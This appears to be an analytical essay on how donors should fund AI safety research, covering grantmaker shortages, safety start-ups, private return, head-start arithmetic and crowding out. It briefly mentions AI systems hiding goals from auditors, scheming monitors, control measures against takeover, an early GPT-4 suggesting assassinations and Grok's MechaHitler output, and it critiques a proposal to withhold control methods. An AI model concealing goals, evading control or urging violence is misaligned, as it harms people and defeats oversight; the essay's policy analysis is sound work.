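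Coefficient Giving says that staff time is now the main limit on its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars but have very few advisers to find and check projects. The piece was meant to recruit grantmakers for Coefficient Giving, which was a reason to emphasise the shortage. FAR.AI reports a similar limit in its much smaller programme, which considers only researchers nominated by experts because FAR.AI cannot evaluate more.

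Other donors are acting on the same view. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces that the Long-Term Future Fund is closing and that a fund with full-time staff will replace it. The new fund will support young organisations so that the field can use the money the fund's managers expect it to receive. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is looking for founders to work on basic safety problems "that no one owns".

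Work can be neglected even though donors have plenty of money, because it also needs people, computing and access. Coefficient Giving still expects to reject many good proposals. It has also cut the number of approvers for a typical grant to two, which speeds up decisions but leaves fewer chances to catch weak proposals.

### The argument over safety start-ups

Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes argue in *AI safety needs startups* (2026) that start-ups could bring in both money and founders. Investors put an estimated $190 billion into AI in 2025, and one young company raised $180 million in a single round, which they compare to what some of the largest safety donors spend in a year. The comparison is already out of date, since Coefficient Giving committed almost twice that amount in August 2026 alone. But a company with many possible investors is still less vulnerable if one funder changes its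 mind.

Mawby and Landes also value customers as a source of information. Researchers can spend years on a problem that interests only their funders, whereas a company soon learns if nobody wants its product. A company also gains access to the businesses where people use AI. Mawby and Landes compare this to the prevention of card fraud, which shops, payment processors and card networks can all help to stop before a bank releases the money. If companies can buy a safety product, governments can require them to use it. Mawby was building a safety company at the time, and Landes worked for BlueDot, which trains founders, so both had an interest in the conclusion.

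Revenue is useful feedback about what customers want, but it measures only the benefit they will pay for. Suppose two products each cost $3 million to develop. One prevents $100 million in harm to the public, of which the seller captures 2%, or $2 million. The other prevents $20 million in harm to its buyers, of which the seller captures 30%, or $6 million. Unless a donor pays for the first product, a start-up that follows its revenue will choose the second, although the first prevents five times as much harm.

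Critics in the discussion of *AI safety needs startups* said safety companies had a very bad record of keeping to their purpose. Mawby and Landes agreed that Anthropic was the strongest example, since it began as a safety company and now speeds up AI progress, but noted that it had also argued for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. They did not know of enough cases to call drift a structural flaw. Another critic objected even to safety companies succeeding, arguing that AI's remaining faults slow its adoption and that better alignment could let companies race harder.

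*AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, an essay from the research group Apart, supports commercial safety work but warns founders that investors want profit. It advises them to take investment late, keep control, and avoid rapid growth until the company's income depends on work that improves safety. The essay contrasts $67 billion a year for AI development with $250 million for safety. A commenter objected that the first figure must include much work on reliability, security and monitoring, and the reply conceded the point, so the gap in pure safety spending may be smaller than these figures suggest.

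Few organisations have changed form, and their histories do not settle the dispute. OpenAI was a non-profit when it received $30 million from Open Philanthropy, and it added a for-profit arm in 2019. It then turned RLHF into a product, but also became one of the companies that independent evaluators most need to examine. Apollo Research took on investors to build monitoring tools, but its later work inside OpenAI shows that it had not abandoned evaluations for products. Its independence could suffer if a developer it evaluates also becomes a valuable customer. Apollo's grant from the Frontier Model Forum's fund was for monitors that detect scheming, which is close to what its investors are paying it to develop.

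AI safety organizations can also grow as non-profits. Redwood's new grant averages $35 million a year, and FAR.AI raised its $30 million mostly from charities. *Should you start a for profit AI safety org* recommends the commercial route mainly to people turned down by the few large donors, and warns that it can distort their aims. Difficulty getting grants is a weaker reason to start a company now that donors are looking for more projects, although applicants may still need investors if donors dislike their idea.

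### When AI systems do the research

Automation could relieve the shortage of researchers. In an experiment Anthropic reported in August 2026, Claude found fixes for all ten alignment failures. But it is easier to measure success at fixing a known fault than at finding a rare failure nobody has seen, or at judging an answer that no person can check.

Suppose a $1 million project spends $700,000 on researchers, $200,000 on computing and $100,000 on experts who check the results. If automation cuts the cost of the researchers by 90%, the project costs $370,000, more than half of it for computing. A donor with $10 million can then pay for 27 projects instead of ten. But if the available experts can check only ten projects a year, the other 17 will have to wait. Cheaper research also doesn't help an auditor who lacks permission to examine the model.

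Funders have started to pay for more computing. Coefficient Giving encourages organisations to ask for larger computing budgets, and the Alignment Project offered cloud computing for experiments that most academics could not afford. In *Coordination and accountability*, a call for proposals that follows one on computing hardware, Foresight Institute seeks ways to build a stronger independent research community. AI companies start with an advantage because they own much of the computing they need and can use their newest models before anyone else.

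Outside auditors may end up using those companies' models too. If an auditor asks Claude to examine another copy of Claude and it reports no hidden goals, the auditor has to find out whether there were none or Claude omitted them. Open Philanthropy's 2025 list included the question of when people can verify alignment research done by AI systems. The question was listed under conceptual work, one of the areas for which Open Philanthropy set a high bar.

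## Whether research should be sorted by its private return

Donors with too few staff need a quick way to decide which projects not to fund. One proposal is to sort research by its private return. Companies fund the safety research that is profitable for them, so philanthropic money spent there changes little. On this argument, philanthropy should fund the research that is not profitable for companies.

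In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) make a more careful version of this case to governments and foundations. Alignment work often reduces the risk of large-scale accidents and misuse while also making AI systems more useful. Where the two effects do not go together, they advise funders to favour work with the highest ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness.

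They expect companies to neglect such work partly because a company that spends money on a shared risk can fall behind a rival that doesn't. A company also learns quickly from users' complaints when its product is bad, but it may have no good way to tell whether a rare disaster has become less likely. And a company may capture much of the value of its AI while bearing little of the harm from a catastrophe. This already happens with smaller harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that when someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers harm that the developer doesn't.

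Guest and his co-authors do not tell donors to refuse useful work. A donor that funds the best ratios first will move on to worse ones as its budget grows, and Coefficient Giving may already be far down its list. They also admit that experts disagree about which projects have the best ratios, and that they had not measured how much of the benefit companies capture or how much of the risk they bear.

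A ratio can also mislead. Suppose two projects each cost $1 million. One prevents $50 million of expected harm and adds $25 million of usefulness, a ratio of 2. The other prevents $2 million of harm and adds $100,000 of usefulness, a ratio of 20. Even if no company would do the second project, the first is the better grant if there is more than a 4% chance that no company would do it either. The ratio helps a donor judge whether companies will do the work anyway, but the donor also has to ask how much the work would achieve.

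### Private return by date, project and industry

In December 2023, Guest and colleagues gave four examples of work that might have a high ratio: making AI systems averse to gaining power, making them honest, detecting unusual behaviour, and building model organisms of misalignment. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had published research related to at least three of these, so a donor who relied on the 2023 list would have underestimated how much of this work companies would do.

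Any estimate of a research area's private return therefore needs a date. No company sold a product trained with RLHF in 2017, but OpenAI was selling one by 2022. Research that looks uncommercial when a donor approves a three-year grant may be ordinary product work by the grant's final year.

The private return also varies within an area, so sorting whole areas would group a probe that screens one company's traffic with an explanation of superposition that helps every company.

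Research can also be profitable for an industry but unprofitable for every firm in it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The chatbot saves the agencies money but sometimes causes accidents, for example by giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety training, which helps every agency, and then negotiates a fee with each one. Each agency can then pay for extra training that helps only itself.

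In Tsoy's model, the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take sales from its rivals, so part of its gain comes at their expense. The supplier may spend too little, because it receives only part of the benefit through fees. If safety training costs $6 million and is worth $1 million to each of ten agencies, the industry would gain a net $4 million. But a supplier that recovers 40% of the benefit through fees would lose $2 million, and no agency would pay $6 million to gain $1 million.

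A donor who looked only at each firm's private return would conclude that this training needed charity, although the ten agencies could pay for it together. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that the law could make AI developers share such costs by requiring them to buy insurance from an insurer they own jointly, which would in effect require them to join a shared safety research venture. The Frontier Model Forum's small grant fund already works a little like this, but it is voluntary.

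Tsoy's model covers common errors that more training data can reduce, and excludes catastrophes. Much of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the industry, so even a venture that served all its members perfectly would spend too little on preventing one. The sorting argument is stronger for research on preventing catastrophes because the private return is low for the industry as well as for each firm.

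### When uptake is the purpose of a grant

Philanthropic money changes little only if companies would have paid for the research at about the same time without it. But a grant may be the reason they pay, because an early project can show that a method works, lower the cost of using it, or train people whom companies later hire. For example, Cunningham went from grant-supported research on sparse autoencoders to leading Anthropic's work on jailbreak classifiers.

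Company funding for such an area doesn't by itself show whether donors wasted their money. If the donors brought the companies in, it is evidence of success, since a small grant led to much larger spending. But the companies might have come anyway. They also took up red teaming, for example, which the security industry would probably have sold without any help from safety donors.

Some safety research aims to raise the private return. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends improving the performance of safe designs, so that developers lose less by choosing them. One of its examples is written reasoning, which improves models' performance and is easier to oversee. The performance gain counts against such a project under the ratio in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, but it may persuade a company with no interest in safety to use the safer design.

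### Adding time to the funding rule

The static rule asks whether a firm would fund a project. Once firms may fund it later, a donor also has to ask how much sooner a grant would get it done. If the grant brings the work forward by *T* years, and the work yields benefits worth *b* a year, the gross value of the grant is *bT*. The net value is

*bT* − *c* − *H*,

where *c* is the cost of the grant and *H* is any harm from making AI more capable sooner.

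If a project costs $10 million and yields $20 million a year, a grant that brings it forward by three years is worth $60 million gross and $50 million net, leaving out harm. A one-year head start is worth $10 million net. A three-month head start loses $5 million, because the donor pays the full $10 million for $5 million of benefit. The grant breaks even at *T* = *c*/*b*, which is six months here.

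The harm a grant does depends on when products can use the work. Suppose the grant does $15 million of harm for each year it speeds up commercial AI. If products can use the work at once, commercial AI gains the same head start as safety research. If they can't use it for another two years, a three-year head start for safety research speeds up commercial AI by only one year, and one of two years or less doesn't speed it up at all.

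| Head start | Net value without harm | Products can use the work at once | Products can use it after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $50 million | $5 million | $35 million |
| 1 year | $10 million | −$5 million | $10 million |
| 3 months | −$5 million | −$8.75 million | −$5 million |

When products can use the work immediately, each year of head start is worth only $5 million after subtracting the harm, and the head start needed to break even rises from six months to two years. If the yearly harm exceeded the yearly benefit, a longer head start would make the grant worse.

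The rule depends on several judgements that a donor could easily get wrong, including the value of the early years. Much of the follow-up research that Christiano hoped RLHF would allow needed stronger models than existed at the time, so *b* may have been small while only safety researchers were using the method.

Another is the company's saving. If a company would have spent the same $10 million three months later, the grant saves it that money, and subtracting the whole $10 million gives that saving no value. Someone who valued the company's money as highly as the donor's would put the three-month grant at almost $5 million rather than minus $5 million. Someone who expected the company to spend the saving on capabilities would add to *H* instead.

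The head start is uncertain, and a small chance that nobody else will ever do the work can outweigh everything else. Suppose a donor is 90% sure that, without a grant, a company will do the work within three months, but thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody will do it for 20 years. The average head start is then a little over 2.2 years, and the grant is worth $34.5 million before subtracting any harm. A donor who sorted by the most likely outcome would leave the project to companies. For the same reason, Habryka's failure to find an independent RLHF team matters more to a donor than whether companies would probably have built the method soon.

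### Whether companies cancel out a donor's work

A 2026 forum post, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, gives a newer argument for avoiding commercially useful research. It describes two ways other people's responses might undo a donor's contribution.

A profit-seeking company should fund safety research until another dollar spent on it earns no more than a dollar spent on capabilities. If that point is at $100 million and donors fund $20 million of the same work, the company can cut its own spending to $80 million. Total safety spending stays the same, and the company has $20 million more for other things, including faster capabilities development. If the donors publish the work, every company that would have paid for it saves money.

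This is complete crowding out, which requires the donors' work to be a perfect substitute for the company's. The post lists exceptions. People who care about preventing catastrophe may do the work better than the company would have, and may stop it from hiding a fault it should fix. Some companies may also pay for safety beyond what is profitable. According to the post, ignoring this effect has probably not distorted past funding much, because until recently companies had little commercial reason to do work relevant to the worst risks. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face strengthened their commercial reasons to do so.

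The other mechanism in the post is public alarm. Visible failures make companies, governments and the public more aware of risk, so they put more effort into safety. That effort prevents some failures, people relax, and effort falls again, which the post compares to a thermostat. Safety work that prevents visible failures may therefore just replace work that those failures would have prompted, even if no company would have done the same project.

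How much this matters depends on the strength of the response. Let *R* be the number of incidents in a year with no safety work, and let each unit of safety work prevent one incident. Donors pay for *G* units. Companies and governments add *k* units for each of the *W* incidents that still happen. Then

*W* = *R* − *G* − *kW*, which gives *W* = (*R* − *G*) / (1 + *k*),

and each extra unit from donors raises total safety work by 1 / (1 + *k*). With *R* at 100 and *k* at 4, there are 20 incidents when donors do nothing, and the others do 80 units of work. If donors add ten units, incidents fall to 18 and the others cut back to 72 units. The total rises by only two units, from 80 to 82, so the response has cancelled 80% of what donors did. If *k* were 1, it would cancel half. It would cancel everything only if companies and governments refused to tolerate a single extra incident.

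Road safety offers a loose comparison. In a 1975 study of car safety rules, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that riskier driving had offset virtually all the lives the rules should have saved. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), which cites the study, describes the offset as only partial.

The forum post argues that some work could do slight harm, beyond merely having little effect. Its author hopes that large but containable incidents will lead governments to agree a treaty before AI systems are able to take over, so preventing those incidents could be counterproductive. On this view, companies should hold back some AI control methods, which limit what an untrustworthy system can do, until a system could take over without them. The author prefers to fund policy advocacy, ways to verify a treaty, and ambitious alignment research that would not hide today's failures. Guest and colleagues had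 made a milder version of the point, writing that it may have been good that Microsoft did not train its abusive chatbot, Sydney, better, because Sydney's behaviour alerted people to a problem without doing much harm.

This policy is dangerous because incidents have victims, and nobody can be confident that the next one will be large enough to cause alarm but small enough to contain. The post's author does not know when control methods will become necessary or how long companies would need to install them. A developer who waited for clear evidence that a model could take over might not get it until the model had done so. Misalignment tests can raise alarm with much less harm, although, as the author points out, a company may then fix the problem before outsiders take it seriously.

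It is also unclear whether developers respond strongly enough to risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, whichever of them caused it. The harm therefore cancels out when a developer compares deploying now with letting a rival go first. Only the prize for winning affects the choice, so a worse catastrophe does not slow anyone down. A model by Fudenberg and Koh gives a different result, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In that model, two firms can race forever when risk is low but not when it is high.

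*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development responded mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk, or their position in the race. Falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. A laboratory game is weak evidence of how a board of directors would behave, but the result suggests that a company's response to an incident may depend on how close its rivals are.

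Real companies do respond to some extent. In 2026, OpenAI twice paused training over its agents' behaviour, though it resumed within weeks. An incident at one company also differs from a shared catastrophe, because that company itself loses time, faces lawsuits and suffers damage to its reputation.

Weak responses to incidents by companies and governments would undermine both halves of the forum post's advice. Such responses would not cancel out a donor's work, but more incidents would not bring much extra safety either. A donor who prefers incidents to prevention has to believe that the response will be strong and lead to the right policies.

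### How safety research could raise risk

Safety research might also persuade someone to deploy a system that is still too dangerous, which Guest and colleagues call the dangerous valley problem. Suppose a new AI system would bring $2 billion in benefits, including $1 billion for the developer, while a disaster would cost the world $100 billion, of which the developer would bear $5 billion.

The developer will deploy the system if the chance of disaster is below 20%, but deployment is good for the world only below 2%. At 30%, the developer does not deploy it. If research lowers the chance to 10%, the developer deploys the system and the world loses $8 billion on average, so partial progress has made things worse. If research lowers the chance to 1%, the world gains $1 billion on average. Making the developer liable for a larger share of the damage would lower its 20% limit and so narrow the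 range of risk in which it deploys a system that is bad for the world.

A team that includes the governance researcher Robert Trager built GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* to explore a similar question, whether safety breakthroughs always make AI systems safer. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical research is plausibly very important but may not be enough alone, because its effect also depends on how developers deploy and govern it.

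*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a 2025 forum post, applies similar reasoning to the choice of research topic. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow deployment until the problems obvious to them seem solved, but they may allow it without noticing obscure ones. Solving the obvious problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the obscure ones. The post recommends making obscure problems easier to recognise, which would give leaders a reason to wait.

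Critics in the discussion doubted that leaders wait at all. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself MechaHitler. If developers deploy regardless of obvious faults, fixing those faults makes the deployed systems safer without speeding up deployment. The post's author also considers a reply based on Christiano's defence of RLHF, that researchers may have to solve obvious problems first to gain the skills and knowledge for obscure ones. The author answers that some problems may be even more obscure, and safer to work on.

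Safety research can also speed up capabilities, which is a more direct risk. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) advises researchers to improve safety relative to general capabilities and, if they want to be especially cautious, to avoid adding to capabilities at all. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, notes that people once objected to RLHF for this reason and now object to interpretability and evaluations. He adds that concern about AI safety contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which may have sped up capabilities much more than most papers do.

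The size of the effect is disputed. Guest and colleagues think accidental contributions to capabilities may be small, because so many people already work on capabilities deliberately. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* even describes a case in which capability research helps safety. If each improvement in usefulness is worth less than the one before, a developer with a more useful model can give up more usefulness for safety. This applies only to developers willing to make that trade.

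Alignment can also help people who want to do harm. An early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet harmless, suggested assassinating named AI researchers when a tester posed as an anti-AI radical. OpenAI never meant to release that version, but the example shows that a model can be more dangerous when it follows its user more faithfully. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats alignment's overall effect on misuse as an empirical question. Even if alignment increases misuse, it could still be worth having if it reduces other risks by more.

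Another objection, raised by one critic, is that safety teams inside AI companies do more to make the companies look safe than to make them safe, which weakens pressure for outside limits. In reply to a similar post, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, an organisation with a job board said that such work was not harmful overall and could be the best career step for some people. Both claims are hard to test because doing so would require knowing what regulators would have done if the companies had looked less safe.

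These risks give donors another reason to be careful with useful research, but not all of them support sorting by private return. According to one forum argument, careful companies adopt costly safety measures and fall behind reckless ones that ignore them. Both kinds of company adopt methods that improve their products, so this danger is greatest for unprofitable research, which is the kind the sorting argument favours.

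The critics generally don't conclude that safety research should stop. Schmied puts the chance that AI safety work has been good overall at about 60%, and says he could easily change his mind. Guest and colleagues are much more optimistic, and expect that funders can reduce the problems enough to make alignment work very beneficial. Among other things, they suggest asking how each project might increase risk and whether anything can prevent that. In the time-dependent rule, this means estimating *H* separately for each grant.

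### Four rules for a donor

A donor could sort whole areas or individual projects by private return, fund an area until companies take it up, or ignore private return and estimate the counterfactual effect of each grant. Each rule leads to different funding decisions about RLHF in 2017 and interpretability in 2020.

| Rule | RLHF in 2017 | Interpretability in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sort by area | Fund it, since no product used it | Fund it, unless explainable AI counts as the same area |
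| Sort by project | Fund methods for answers people can't judge | Fund research into how networks compute, and leave loan explanations to lenders |
| Fund until uptake, then leave | Fund the method, then leave in early 2022 | Fund it, then leave in about 2025 |
| Estimate the effect directly | Fund it if the expected head start outweighs cost and harm | Favour new researchers over teams that companies already employ |

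Sorting by area takes the least effort and would have favored supporting RLHF, but it is based only on the market at the time. OpenAI and DeepMind were already paying for the research in 2017, and DeepMind was advertising its practical advantages, so a donor who counted corporate salaries could have reached the opposite answer. For interpretability, the answer depends on whether the area includes explainable AI, which already had customers, unlike Olah's research.

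Sorting by project handles that difference well, but it could have gone wrong on RLHF. The basic method had the clearest practical uses, so a donor following this rule would have left it to the laboratories and funded work on harder problems, such as supervising answers that people can't judge. But Christiano's plans for those problems built on the basic method. A project with a high private return may be a necessary step towards one with none. The rule would also have been hard to apply to linear probes in 2020, because a donor had no obvious way to tell that they would become useful in jailbreak defences before more ambitious methods did.

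A donor who funds an area until industry takes it up doesn't have to predict the market. In RLHF, that donor would have left after OpenAI made InstructGPT its default in January 2022. But this rule treats a grant that speeds up work by three months like one that speeds it up by three years, and it ignores the harm from faster capabilities. It also requires the donor to recognise uptake. In interpretability, Goodfire's $50 million round in April 2025 would be a reasonable marker, but leaving the whole area then would have meant leaving independent auditing too. Leaving is also hard, because, as one commenter on an older forum post observed, it can be very difficult to stop a kind of work once people earn their living from it, especially if only they are qualified to judge it.

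The right question is how much difference a grant would make. To estimate that directly in 2017, a donor would have had to guess when companies would develop RLHF without safety researchers, and when language models would be good enough for it to matter commercially. Most machine-learning researchers thought the method impractical, which suggested that a grant could give it a long head start. But OpenAI and DeepMind were already working on it, which suggested a short one for any grant that merely added money there. The size of the grant matters too. If RLHF was worth $20 million a year, a grant as small as Christiano's $50,000 would have paid for itself by bringing the method forward by one day, ignoring any harm. Adding $10 million to a team that already had enough money might never have paid for itself.

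Under the same approach, a funder in 2020 would have had little reason to pay for Olah's interpretability team, since OpenAI was already doing so. Funding the training of new researchers, or giving academics the means to study large models, would probably have had more effect.

However, the answer depends on guesses that nobody can check, even years later. Christiano and Habryka knew the history of RLHF as well as almost anyone and still disagreed about how much sooner ChatGPT would bring AGI. A donor who already likes a project can assume a long head start and a small harm to get a favorable result. Outsiders can argue about private return more easily because they can see what each firm sells, even if they can't see how much it gains.

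Donors need to know more than a research area's private return. Delaney and colleagues told funders to also ask how promising the research is, whether it has other benefits or does harm, and whether they are the right institution to pay for it. They suggested, for example, that universities might be particularly well suited to interpretability.

A donor can combine the rules by using private return as evidence about the head start. An obvious buyer suggests a short head start and the lack of one suggests a long one, but neither is conclusive. A full estimate takes staff time, so for a $100,000 grant it may be enough to check quickly whether any company has a reason to do the project soon. For a $100 million grant, a mistake about the head start or the harm could cost far more than months of staff time spent estimating them.
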